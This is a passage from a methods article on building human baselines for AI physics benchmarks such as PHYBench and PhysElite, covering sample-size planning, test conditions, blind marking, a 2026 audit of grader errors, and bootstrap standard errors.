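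The question term drops out if the estimand is the mean over exactly these 500 questions and every question has answers and counts equally, because chance then plays no part in which questions the baseline includes. If only a random q of the 500 questions have answers, the term is multiplied by 1 − q/500. If researchers want to make a claim about olympiad-style physics in general, the 500 questions are a sample and the term stays.

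The table gives standard errors in percentage points, calculated with the same assumed shares for about 560 answers.

| Plan | People | Answers each | Questions as a sample | Exactly these 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions shared out | 10 | 56 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| All 500 questions shared out | 20 | 28 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| All 500 questions shared out | 40 | 14 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| All 500 questions shared out | 81 | 7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
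| All 500 questions shared out | 160 | 3 or 4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Everyone answers the same seven | 81 | 7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The common subset does very badly here because performance on seven questions is a poor guide to performance on the other 493. Judd and colleagues reach the same conclusion for experiments that compare two conditions. For a fixed number of answers per person, giving everyone different items always yields more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones, as long as there are enough items to go round, as there are in a benchmark of 500 questions.

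They also show that enlarging only one of the two samples eventually stops helping. If 10 people each answered all 500 questions, they would spend a total of 2,500 hours, and the standard error for the fixed benchmark would still be 4.9 points. The 81 students reach 2.3 points in about 280 hours. Psychologists usually have too few items rather than too few participants. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

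### The design effect

Researchers can get to nearly the same answer by a shortcut. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between participants, here 0.10. When each participant gives m answers, the variance of the mean is larger than for the same number of independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

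*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) explains the formula for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. In a human baseline, the group is one participant's set of answers. When 81 students give 559 answers, the average per student, m, is 6.9 and the design effect is 1.59, so the answers are equivalent to about 352 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.1 points, equal to the published ± 2.1, to 2.6. If 10 people gave 56 answers each, the design effect would be 6.5, and the 560 answers would be equivalent to only 86 independent ones.

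The result depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which nobody has published for PHYBench. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in practice between 0 and 0.20, although for groups of people rather than groups of answers. If ρ were 0.20, the standard error for the 81 students would be 3.0 points.

The same formula applies to answers grouped by question. If 81 people answer the same seven questions and ρ for questions is 0.30, the design effect is 1 + 80 × 0.3 = 25, so the 567 answers give about as much information as 23 independent answers.

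Uneven workloads make the design effect larger. Rutterford and colleagues give a correction that uses the mean workload m̄ and the coefficient of variation CV, which is the standard deviation of the workloads divided by their mean:

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

They recommend allowing for uneven group sizes when CV is above 0.23. At PHYBench the correction can't be large, because nobody had more than eight questions. Even if 70 students had answered all eight and the rest almost none, the design effect would be about 1.7. The correction can be much larger in an open-ended online study. If 80 people answered five questions each and one person answered 159, the total would again be 559 answers from 81 people, but the design effect would be 5.8 and the standard error 4.9 points. Capping the number of questions per person prevents such a large imbalance.

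### Covering every question

If the 559 PHYBench answers had been spread over the 500 questions at random, the chance that a given question got none would be (499/500)^559, or about 33%. About 163 questions would then have no answer, 183 would have one, and 154 would have two or more. A planned assignment could have given one answer to 441 questions and two to the other 59. Only the planned assignment comes close to meeting the conditions for dropping the question term. Qiu and colleagues don't give the distribution in the main text of their paper, so readers can't tell which assignment is closer to what happened.

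The published counts also leave unclear how Qiu and colleagues used the students' feedback to cut an earlier pool of 757 questions to 500. The 648 assignments were too few to cover all 757 questions even once. Since 559 of the valid answers were to retained questions, at most 89 assignments could have gone to the 257 discarded ones, so at least 168 of those would have had no student. Perhaps the students reviewed more questions than the eight they each answered for the baseline, or reviewers dropped many questions for other reasons.

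Planning the coverage takes little effort. An organiser can shuffle the questions within each topic and difficulty level and deal them out in order, eight to a person, starting again when the list runs out. When someone drops out, their questions go to the next person in line. *Optimizing balanced incomplete block designs for educational assessments* shows how to compute an assignment when there are more constraints, but most baselines won't need that. Statistical methods can correct for some uneven coverage afterwards, but they can't supply answers to questions that nobody attempted.

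### Planning the size of the study

Planning starts with a pilot in which a few people all answer the same questions, because a full table makes it easiest to separate the variance into parts for people, questions and the residual. In the invented grid of five physicists and ten questions, the variance of the five people's scores is 0.078. Adjusting the fifty marks for each person's and each question's average departure from the overall mean leaves a residual variance of 0.158. Each person's score averages over ten questions, so 0.158/10 of the 0.078 is noise, which leaves 0.062 for real differences between people. The variance of the ten questions' success rates also happens to be 0.078. Each rate averages over only five people, so subtracting 0.158/5 leaves 0.047 for differences between questions. The shares of the total variance are therefore about 23% people, 17% questions and 59% residual.

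Estimates from five people are very rough. Rutterford and colleagues note that intraclass correlations often have wide confidence intervals, and that trial planners often use a cautiously high value. Researchers can also recalculate the required sample size partway through recruitment, but Rutterford and colleagues point out that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes reliable.

With seven answers per person and the shares assumed for PHYBench, reaching a standard error of 2 points would take about 110 people for a claim about exactly the 500 questions, evenly covered, and about 170 for a claim about similar questions in general. Some assigned questions will come back blank or unusable. PHYBench received 559 valid answers from 648 assignments, and at that rate each participant would need eight questions to produce about seven valid answers.

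It usually isn't worth going all the way to one question per person, because recruiting and screening each participant costs money. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for the cheapest balance, in which the best number of answers per person is

√(within-person variance / between-person variance) × √(cost per person / cost per answer)

If differences between people account for 10% of the variance, the first factor is √(0.9/0.1) = 3. If an answer costs $23 (half an hour at $46) and recruiting someone costs $100, the best number of questions per person is about six. If recruiting costs $400, it is about 12 or 13. PHYBench's eight questions per student was sensible by this calculation.

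With few participants, researchers should also widen the confidence interval. The usual interval of two standard errors either side is accurate only for large samples. For 10 people, the multiplier from the t-distribution is about 2.26, so a standard error of 5.2 points gives an interval of nearly 12 points either side.

This advice is for estimating a mean, and seven answers per person are too few to measure individuals, as an upper quartile or a best score requires. Gonzalez and Rutkowski simulated 4,000 test-takers on a pool of 56 questions and compared designs in which each person answered 56, 24, 16 or 8 of them. The estimated group mean barely changed. But their model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and with eight questions the estimated abilities had a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with a true value of 0.99. Raw percentages overstate the spread, because luck adds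 to it. Under the PHYBench assumptions, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, while scores on seven questions have a standard deviation of 23. Some students reach the top quarter because they drew easy questions, so an upper quartile from short tests tends to be too high.

### Deciding when to stop

Researchers often recruit in waves and need a rule for when to stop. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently language models keep up an assigned identity under questioning, and interviewed real people for comparison. They recruited people in five waves, for running totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63, and stopped once the scores had stabilised. They checked this with a t-test comparing everyone recruited so far with everyone recruited up to the previous wave. None of the differences on their three measures was statistically significant.

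This test was very unlikely to find a difference because the final group of 63 included all 53 people from the earlier group, so the two averages were bound to be close. The t-test also assumes two separate groups. With equal spread in both, the ten added people would have had to average about 2.3 standard deviations away from the earlier 53 to produce a significant result. If those ten had been compared directly with the 53, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations would have been significant.

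The scores were reasonably precise. With 63 people, Kim and colleagues report a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.07 for external consistency, which measures whether people's claims fit real-world facts. The mean had settled, but the standard deviation had nearly doubled from 0.04 in the first wave of 20 people, so the standard error was about 0.009 both times.

A better rule is to set the required precision in advance, for example "recruit at least 40 people, then stop when the standard error, calculated with the design effect, is below 2.5 points". The minimum guards against stopping early because the first few people happened to have similar scores. The rule shouldn't depend on the human score, since a team that stops when the humans are well ahead of the model will tend to overstate that score. Fixing the number of people in advance is even easier to check.

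Kim and colleagues recruited participants by having people pass the invitation on to others they knew. The researchers acknowledge that the sample leaned towards Korean nationals. No stopping rule would have fixed this, because a later wave recruited through the same contacts would probably have leaned the same way.

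## Running the test and marking the answers

The organisers must decide what people and models may use, how long they may take, and what counts as a correct answer. These decisions can change a score by far more than chance error does. On PhysElite, letting one model run Python code raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points. On PHYBench, changing the marker and removing faulty questions raised another model's accuracy by more than 60 points.

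### Conditions for each side

The test conditions include the time allowed, the number of attempts, the form of the answer, the language of the questions, and whether participants may use calculators, books, web search or code. The published accounts of PHYBench and PhysElite don't specify several of these.

| Condition | PHYBench students | PHYBench models | PhysElite students | PhysElite models |
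|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three hours for eight problems | No clock; output limit for some | Up to 45 minutes a problem if timed | No clock |
| Calculator or code | Not stated | Not stated | Calculator if timed | None |
| Books or web | Not stated | Not stated | None if timed | None |
| Score used | One answer | Average over answers | Best of two or three students | Average of two languages |
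| Language | Not stated | English | Not stated | Chinese and English |

PHYBench's students had an average of 22.5 minutes per problem. A time limit makes a test partly a measure of speed, since a student who might have solved a problem in 40 minutes counts as unable to solve it. The nearest equivalent for a model is a limit on how much text it may produce. Qiu and colleagues capped the models they ran on their own machines at 32,768 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek-R1, one of the better models of the time, used an average of 10,636 tokens per problem.

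Xu and colleagues gave students in the timed PhysElite sessions a calculator but gave the models no tools. This difference matters little for the two thirds of problems whose answer is a formula, but it matters more for the 1,449 problems with numerical answers. In a separate experiment on 400 problems, two models could run Python up to three times per problem, without internet access. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 3.5 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 15. Opus had scored 28.1% on the full benchmark without tools, so with them it might have come much closer to the students' 48.5%. Its gain on the full benchmark could differ from 15 points, because Xu and colleagues deliberately included a higher proportion of numerical and equation problems in the smaller set.

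The number of attempts can matter even more. Qiu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly on the 100 PHYBench questions that have public answers. It scored 38.7% on a single attempt and 42.0% when only the most common of 32 answers counted. When one correct answer among the 32 was enough, it scored 65.9%, above the students' 61.9%. That last score is a poor match for a student who hands in one sheet, because someone has to know the answer already to pick the correct attempt. A majority vote doesn't require knowing the answer and is more like a student checking the work before submitting it.

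Almost every model did better in English than in Chinese on PhysElite, whose problems come from Chinese training materials. If the claim is about skill in physics, the human experts and the models should each work in their best language. Averaging scores across the two languages slightly understates most models' skill. The experts and models should also see the same question. On PhysElite, o3-mini worked without the diagrams because it can't process images, and it still came third with 26.2%.

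### Equal conditions or usual ones

Equal conditions are fair when the claim is about ability, such as whether a model can reason through a mechanics problem as well as a medallist can. Anything that does part of the reasoning should then be available to both the model and the human participants, or to neither. Identical rules don't always make conditions equal. A ban on notes puts a student who has forgotten the moment of inertia of a hollow sphere at a serious disadvantage, but a model was probably trained on many textbooks. Giving only the human participants a formula sheet would make that comparison fairer, even though the rules would differ.

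If the claim is about performance on the job, each side should work in its usual way. A laboratory choosing between a physicist and a model wants to know how well the physicist does with textbooks, software and an afternoon, and how well the model does with code and web search. The researchers should then report time and cost as well as accuracy, since either side could probably score higher with more time or money. Web search is still a problem under any rules if the reference answers are online, as they are for 100 PHYBench problems.

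Some studies fit neither claim, such as SciPredict, where apparently only the experts could consult the literature. Comparisons between models can have the same fault. On three of the benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 could use tools but Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't, which may partly explain Gemini's lower scores there.

### Effort and fatigue

Unlike a model, a student may well tire by the eighth hard problem of the afternoon. Organisers can give each participant the questions in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones, and then compare accuracy by position. If people solve 65% of the problems they meet first and 45% of those they meet last, the session was probably too long. With a single time limit for the whole test, such as PHYBench's three hours, people also do worse on the last problems when earlier ones take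 too long. A separate limit for each problem avoids this, but then people can't use time saved on easy problems for hard ones.

Low effort is harder to detect. Organisers can record the time spent on each question and collect the rough work, since a blank answer after two minutes is weaker evidence that the expert couldn't solve the problem than a blank after forty. They can also include a few easy control questions, because a medallist who misses them probably wasn't trying.

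### Covert use of AI

When participants secretly take answers from a model, the human baseline moves towards the model's score. If h is the true human accuracy, m the model's accuracy, and c the share of answers taken from it at random, the measured score is (1 − c)h + cm. With h at 62% and c at 10%, a model that scores 37% would lower the baseline by 2.5 points, and one that scores 90% would raise it by 2.8. But people would probably consult a model mainly on problems they couldn't solve, which would raise the baseline with either model.

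In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested ways to detect and reduce AI use among 250 people taking an online survey about drones. They recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, people who pasted at least once per open question, and people who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

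Simple measures against AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, but with so few people the drop from 8% could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, though it stayed above 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. The people they suspected of using AI tended to take longer than the others, so a fast response was not a sign of AI use. They recommend asking people not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, and recording paste events without blocking them.

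These rates are weak evidence about physics medallists, because the participants were giving opinions for $1.25 and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their detection method would also be weaker on a physics test, because a participant can photograph the question with a phone and copy the answer by hand. A supervised room with phones put away is the safest arrangement. For remote participants, organisers can use screen recording, which Xu and Malkin consider a last resort, or a locked-down exam browser. Asking participants to explain one of their solutions on a short call would probably also deter many people from using AI.

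The PHYBench students solved their problems independently within the time limit, but Qiu and colleagues don't say whether anyone supervised them. The risk of students getting help from a model was smaller then, because the best model did much worse than the average student.

### Rules for blank and invalid sheets

Organisers should decide how to treat blank, unreadable and spoiled answers before they see any of them. Otherwise, they could choose whichever rule gives the more convenient score, perhaps without noticing. A reasonable set of rules looks like this:

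| What happened | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the question but gave no answer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ran out of time or tokens | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gave an answer that the marker can't read | A second reader transcribes it without corrections | A person reads it without corrections |
| Session or server failed before an answer was possible | Missing, and the question goes to someone else | Run again |
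| Had seen the question before | Missing, and the question goes to someone else | Report the score with and without it, if known |
| Broke the rules | Exclude all of that person's answers, and report the score both ways | Run again under the correct rules |

PHYBench seems to have handled unreadable answers differently for models and students. If its marking program can't read a model's formula, the answer scores zero and stays in the average. For the students, Qiu and colleagues report "valid answer sheets" without defining the term, so some of the 89 missing assignments may have been blank or unreadable sheets that were left out of the average.

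### PhysElite's two kinds of attempt

The students' score of 48.5% on PhysElite, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, combines answers from two sources. If a participant had already tried a problem in olympiad training, the researchers re-marked the recorded first attempt. For problems missing from the training archives, fifteen students worked alone without books for up to 45 minutes per problem. The researchers left out any problem that a student reported having seen.

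Xu and colleagues don't say how many answers came from each source, but the archives probably supplied most of them. At 45 minutes each, each participant's roughly 2,000 answers would take 1,500 hours. Even if only a tenth of the answers were timed, each student could have spent up to 150 hours on them. The number of participants is also unclear. The appendix calls the fifteen timed students an "additional group", which suggests there were more participants. But at about 2,000 answers per person, 12 to 17 people would be enough to give each of the 11,586 problems two or three answers.

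The conditions behind an archived attempt are mostly unknown. A student training at home may have had a textbook open, spent two evenings on the problem, or recently read the chapter it was based on. Another may have given up after ten minutes because nothing depended on the result. The archived attempts could therefore be better or worse than the same students' work would have been in a timed session.

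The overall score is an average of the scores from the two sources, weighted by the share of problems each covered. Suppose the archives covered two thirds of the problems. A score of 54% on those and 37.5% on the timed problems would give 48.5% overall, but so would 45% and 55.5%. In the first case, the students would lead Grok-4.2, the best model tested at 33.7%, by about 15 points overall but only about 4 under controlled conditions.

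Publishing separate scores would only partly solve this, because the archived problems may be easier or more familiar than the rest. The researchers could have students who hadn't seen the archived problems attempt a random sample of them under the timed conditions. Comparing the archived and timed attempts on two hundred problems would show roughly how much the conditions matter.

The mixture also affects comparisons between subjects. Optics was the students' best subject, at 57.3%, and Grok-4.2's worst, at 25.4%. This may be a real difference in skill, but it could partly reflect which subjects the archives covered. Weighting the subject scores by number of problems gives 47.6% for the students and 31.6% for Grok-4.2, slightly below the published overall scores.

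PhysElite does well on marking parity, meaning that the same judges marked the human and model answers by the same rules. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged every answer, with instructions that called each one a student's response. They accepted any equivalent formula and any number within 5% of the reference, but an answer with several parts had to be right in every part. The three judges were also among the models being tested, so each helped to mark its own answers.

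PhysElite reports scores for working separately from accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared the judges' scores for working with those of human experts on 800 responses. All 800 came from models, so the judges' reliability on students' answers is unknown. In one disagreement, GPT-5.2 gave half marks to a correct step in an entropy calculation because the response hadn't explained it, while the human expert gave full marks. Students often leave out obvious steps, so a judge like this could underrate their working. This would affect accuracy less, because accuracy depends only on the final answer.

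### How PHYBench marks an answer

PHYBench has models write the final answer in a box using LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas. The marking program extracts the formula and passes it to SymPy, a free program for algebra. SymPy simplifies the model's answer and the reference answer, treating every symbol as positive, then uses algebra and number substitution to test whether they are equal. Only answers that pass this test count towards accuracy.

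To work out the partial credit in the EED score, the program represents each formula as a tree in which every number, symbol, function and operation is a node. It then counts the smallest number of nodes it would have to insert, delete or change to turn one tree into the other, and divides this by the number of nodes in the reference tree to get r. The score is

100 if r = 0; 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6; and 0 if r is larger

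Suppose the reference is 2L sin ωt and the answer is 2L sin 2ωt. If each product counts as one node, the reference tree has seven nodes: two products, the sine, 2, L, ω and t. The wrong answer has one extra node, the second 2, so r = 1/7 and the score is about 46. The program also reduces the penalty when an answer omits a whole term, since that may be a single physical mistake, so removing a block of ten nodes counts as eight changes instead of ten.

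Partial credit is based on how closely a formula resembles the correct one, so it distinguishes a slip from a completely wrong formula. But as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't check whether an answer makes physical sense, for example whether its units are right.

PHYBench also reports that EED is 204% more efficient than accuracy, so that 500 questions scored with EED would give the same precision as about 1,500 scored for accuracy. The calculation divides each model's uncertainty by its score, so a rule that gives every model more points will look more efficient even if it separates the models no better. Measuring how well each score separates two models shows a smaller benefit. From the published uncertainties, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-R1 by 5.0 standard errors on EED and by 4.5 on accuracy. For this pair, switching from accuracy to EED is equivalent to adding about 22% more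 questions.

### The 2026 audit of physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, published an audit of six physics benchmarks, including PHYBench. They had noticed that models scored poorly on these tests while physicists were reporting good results using the models at work. They asked experts to sort the models' apparent mistakes into three groups: model errors, where the answer is wrong; grader errors, where a correct answer was marked wrong; and benchmark errors, where the question is flawed or the reference answer is wrong.

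Only 100 PHYBench questions have public answers, so the test was limited to those. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question, without tools, and stopped once the marking program accepted an answer. The program accepted an answer to 44 questions and rejected every attempt at the other 56. For each of those 56, physics doctoral students examined the attempt with the highest EED score. They attributed 40 of the rejections to errors in the marking program, 13 to errors in the benchmark and 3 to errors by the model.

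The grading program made one of its errors on the rope problem described at the start. The reference answer is √6P/18, and the model gave P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 shows that the two are equal, but the program gave the model zero on both accuracy and EED. SymPy can easily confirm that they are equal, so the program may have failed to read the formula, although Ansari and colleagues don't give the cause.

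One benchmark problem, about two spacecraft moving through a flowing medium, has a wrong reference answer. The task is to find the lowest possible speed of the medium, but the printed formula always simplifies to zero. Qiu and colleagues had found similar faults in OlympiadBench, an older benchmark by other researchers, where 14 of the 36 physics problems they sampled had ambiguous wording or badly extracted answers.

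Ansari and colleagues then removed the 13 faulty questions and tested the models again on the remaining 87, using a language model to mark the answers. GPT-5.6-Sol's mean accuracy over four attempts was 90.2%, compared with 26.5% under the original marking on all 100 questions. Removing the faulty questions explains little of this increase. Even if the model had scored zero on all 13, its original accuracy on the other 87 would have been only 30.5%. The rest of the increase must come from the change of marker, apart from a little chance variation between runs.

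The original marker also ranked the models differently. It put GPT-5.6-Sol at 26.5%, Claude Fable 5 at 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.5%. Under the new marking, they scored 90.2%, 87.6% and 89.9%. The old 20-point spread seems to have come mostly from how each model wrote its formulas.

The results for all six benchmarks suggest that this kind of program is a particular weakness:

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
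|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Grader errors were the most common kind of error on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use fixed rules to compare answers. They were rare on UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, where a language model does some or all of the marking. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the experts repaired faulty questions where they could instead of removing them.

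The experts who audited PHYBench looked only at rejected answers, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the program accepted. They also saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 47 of the 56 PHYBench cases and agreed on 37, or 79%, and a third person settled the other ten. Only six of those ten disagreements were about whether the model was at fault. Even if all six had been decided the other way, most of the rejections would still have been due to faults in the benchmark or its marking.

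### The students' marks

Ansari and colleagues didn't re-mark any of the students' answers. The students' 61.9% and GPT-5.6-Sol's 90.2% come from different markers and different sets of questions, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

Qiu and colleagues describe the marking program in the paper's appendices and list it on the project page under "Machine Evaluation", but neither account explains how the students' sheets were originally marked. The students do have an average EED score of 70.4, so someone presumably typed their formulas into the program. A person copying a handwritten formula would probably write it in a simple, standard form, and might follow the layout of the reference answer. If so, the program would reject fewer correct answers from students than from models.

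The published figures support this explanation. Suppose the program accepts no wrong answers but rejects a share f of the correct ones. The measured accuracy is then the true accuracy multiplied by (1 − f). The students' measured accuracy was 61.9%, so f can't have been more than 38% for them, even if they had solved every problem. If they had solved 75%, f would have been about 17%.

On the 87 sound questions, the program accepted at most 30.5% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers, while the new marker accepted 90.2%. The program therefore rejected at least 66% of the answers that the new marker accepted. That share was at least 48% for Claude Fable 5 and at least 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program seems to have marked all three models more harshly than the students.

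This comparison assumes that the 100 public questions are typical of all 500 and that the new marker is accurate. The first assumption looks reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.7% on the 100 questions and 36.9% on the full set. The comparison also does not directly cover the models of April 2025, which may have written their formulas in ways the program could read more easily.

### Marking people and models together

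The best way to avoid this problem is to mark human and model answers together, without telling the markers which are which. An assistant types each student's final answer exactly as written and puts the models' answers in the same format. Leaving out the working hides most clues about who wrote an answer. The organisers then shuffle the answers to each question and give them to two markers, who work separately. A third marker settles disagreements.

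The organisers should report how often the two markers agreed before the third stepped in, separately for human and model answers. A high agreement rate can be misleading when most answers are correct. If both markers accept 80% of answers at random, they will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With 95% agreement, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

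If there are too many answers for people to mark them all, a program or a language model can mark them first. People should then check every rejected answer and a random sample of the accepted ones, from both the human experts and the models. If they check 100 accepted answers and find no mistakes, the true share of wrongly accepted answers is probably below 3%. Checking only the models' rejected answers would raise the models' scores and leave the human baseline unchanged.

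Organisers should also keep the original sheets so they can correct the human score when someone finds a fault in a question or in the marking. At two minutes per answer, two people could each re-mark all 559 PHYBench sheets in about 19 hours.

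## Computing uncertainty with the bootstrap

After marking the answers, researchers have a single human score, such as PHYBench's 61.9%, and need to know how much it would change with other participants or questions. Repeating the study hundreds of times would show this directly, but it would be too expensive. Researchers instead use the bootstrap to simulate the repetitions by drawing new samples from the answers they already have. Efron introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) as a general method for many kinds of score, including some that have no simple formula for the standard error.

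### The algorithm

1. Choose the resampling unit, which is the thing to redraw: single answers, participants, questions, or participants and questions together.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the score of this resample in the same way as the original score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually 10,000.
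5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 scores. This is the standard error.

For participants, the program looks roughly like this:

```
marks = one list of 0s and 1s for each participant
scores = empty list
repeat 10,000 times:
    sample = draw len(marks) lists from marks, with replacement
    add (sum of marks in sample) / (number of marks in sample) to scores
standard_error = standard deviation of scores
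```

If participants answered different numbers of questions, the number of marks varies between resamples, so the program has to divide by each resample's own count. If the published score is an average over questions, the program should also average over questions in each resample.

The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the target population. The resamples therefore centre on the observed score rather than the true one, so the method can't reveal bias in the sample, such as bias from unusually well-practised volunteers.

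When the bootstrap redraws single answers, a formula can replace the computer simulation. In Efron's simplest example, the data are n values, each 0 or 1, with a share p of 1s, and the bootstrap variance of their average is exactly p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error for independent answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and recommends it only for complicated samples or scores. A human baseline is often a complicated sample because each person gives several answers.

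### A six-person example

Suppose six experts answer eight questions each, with no question shared between experts, and get 7, 6, 6, 3, 3 and 2 right. Together they get 27 of 48 right, or 56.3%.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Resampling answers | 7.2 |
| Resampling participants | 9.7 |
| Resampling participants, with small-sample correction | 10.6 |

To resample answers, the program draws 48 marks with replacement from the pooled 48, ignoring who gave each answer. The resulting standard error of the mean mark is √(0.5625 × 0.4375/48) = 0.072.

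To resample participants, the program draws six people and takes all eight marks of each. One resample might contain people with 7, 7, 6, 6, 3 and 3 correct, for a score of 67%, and the next might contain people with 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 correct, for 40%. The scores vary more because all eight of a strong or weak participant's marks are included or left out together. The standard error is the standard deviation of the six people's scores, 23.7 points, divided by √6.

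Researchers who want to generalize to other experts should resample participants. Resampling answers would be right if all six participants were equally able and their scores differed only by chance. But with eight answers each, chance alone would produce a spread this wide only about 5% of the time.

The small-sample correction is needed because people in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the population average. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) shows that this makes the bootstrap standard error of a mean too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). For six people the factor is 0.913, so the corrected value is 9.7/0.913 = 10.6. Drawing five people instead of six in each resample gives the same result. For 81 people the factor is 0.994, so the correction hardly matters.

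In this factor, n is the number of units in each separately resampled group. Hesterberg taught a course for a British government department that had surveyed people in many groups of two. Resampling within those groups would have made the standard error too small by a factor of √½, or about 29%. The same would happen in a baseline with two answers per question if researchers resampled answers within each question. With one answer per question, every resample would be identical and the standard error would be zero.

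A formula can also replace resampling participants. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up each group's departures from the mean before squaring them. When each participant's answers are treated as a group, it also gives 9.7 points for the six-person example before the small-sample correction. Miller's groups are questions that belong together, such as several about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test, grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

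### Choosing the resampling unit

The right unit to resample depends on whether the claim is about new people, new questions or both. In the invented grid of five physicists and ten questions, which has a mean of 44%, every physicist answered every question, so all four choices are possible. The standard errors here do not include a small-sample correction.

| Redrawn | Claim it supports | Standard error (points) |
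|---|---|---|
| Answers | Each answer comes from a new person on a new question | 7.0 |
| Participants | New people, same questions | 11.2 |
| Questions | Same people, new questions | 8.4 |
| Participants and questions | New people, new questions | 14.8 |

Resampling individual answers gives the smallest uncertainty estimate but supports the least useful claim, because it treats the 50 answers as unrelated even though they came from only five physicists. For a claim about "the mean accuracy of all medallists over these 500 questions", the natural choice is to resample participants. A claim about medallists on olympiad-style physics in general requires resampling both participants and questions.

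Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses the method for redrawing both. The program draws participants and questions separately, then keeps the answers where a drawn participant meets a drawn question:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    p = number of times each participant is drawn
    q = number of times each question is drawn
    weight of each answer = p[its participant] * q[its question]
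    save the weighted average of the marks
```

If the bootstrap draws a participant twice and a question three times, that participant's answer to that question counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends this method and illustrates it with people who respond to a series of items, as participants in a human baseline do.

No bootstrap is exact for such data, as the statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000. Owen works out how far off the available methods are. With the same three parts of the variance as before (people, questions and the residual), the true variance of the mean is

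(ν_people × V_people + ν_questions × V_questions + V_residual) / N

Here N is the number of answers, ν_people is the average number of answers that come from the same person as a given answer, including itself, and ν_questions is the same for questions. Resampling single answers in effect replaces both ν's with 1. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, ν is about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films, so this would make the standard error far too small. The pigeonhole bootstrap replaces each ν with ν + 2 and triples the residual term, which makes the standard error slightly too large in most big data sets. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to data with more than two factors and likewise describes this overestimate as usually mild.

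The pigeonhole bootstrap's error is substantial when the coverage table is thin. Owen's condition for a mild error is that both ν's are well above 2 and the residual doesn't dominate. PHYBench has a ν of about 6.9 for people but only about 1.2 for questions, if its 559 answers were spread evenly. With the variance shares assumed earlier (10% people, 30% questions, 60% residual), the true standard error for new people and new questions is 2.6 points, but the pigeonhole bootstrap would give about 3.9. Owen mentions a correction that subtracts twice the variance found by resampling single answers from the pigeonhole variance. Here that brings the standard error back to 2.6, but in other data the corrected variance can be negative.

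Resampling students is simpler and would also give about 2.6. Since hardly any two students answered the same question, drawing a new student also brings in new questions. That figure would be a little too large for a claim about exactly these 500 questions, for which the same assumptions and even coverage give 2.3.

### Reconstructing PHYBench's ± 2.1

Qiu and colleagues report the students' uncertainties as ± 2.1 for accuracy and ± 1.8 for the EED score. They don't name the resampling unit in that section, but the size of the uncertainties gives some indication of what it was.

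For 559 independent answers with 61.9% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.619 × 0.381/559) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points, which rounds to the published 2.1. This suggests that "±" means one standard error. If 2.1 were the half-width of a 95% interval, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, roughly half the value calculated for 559 independent answers.

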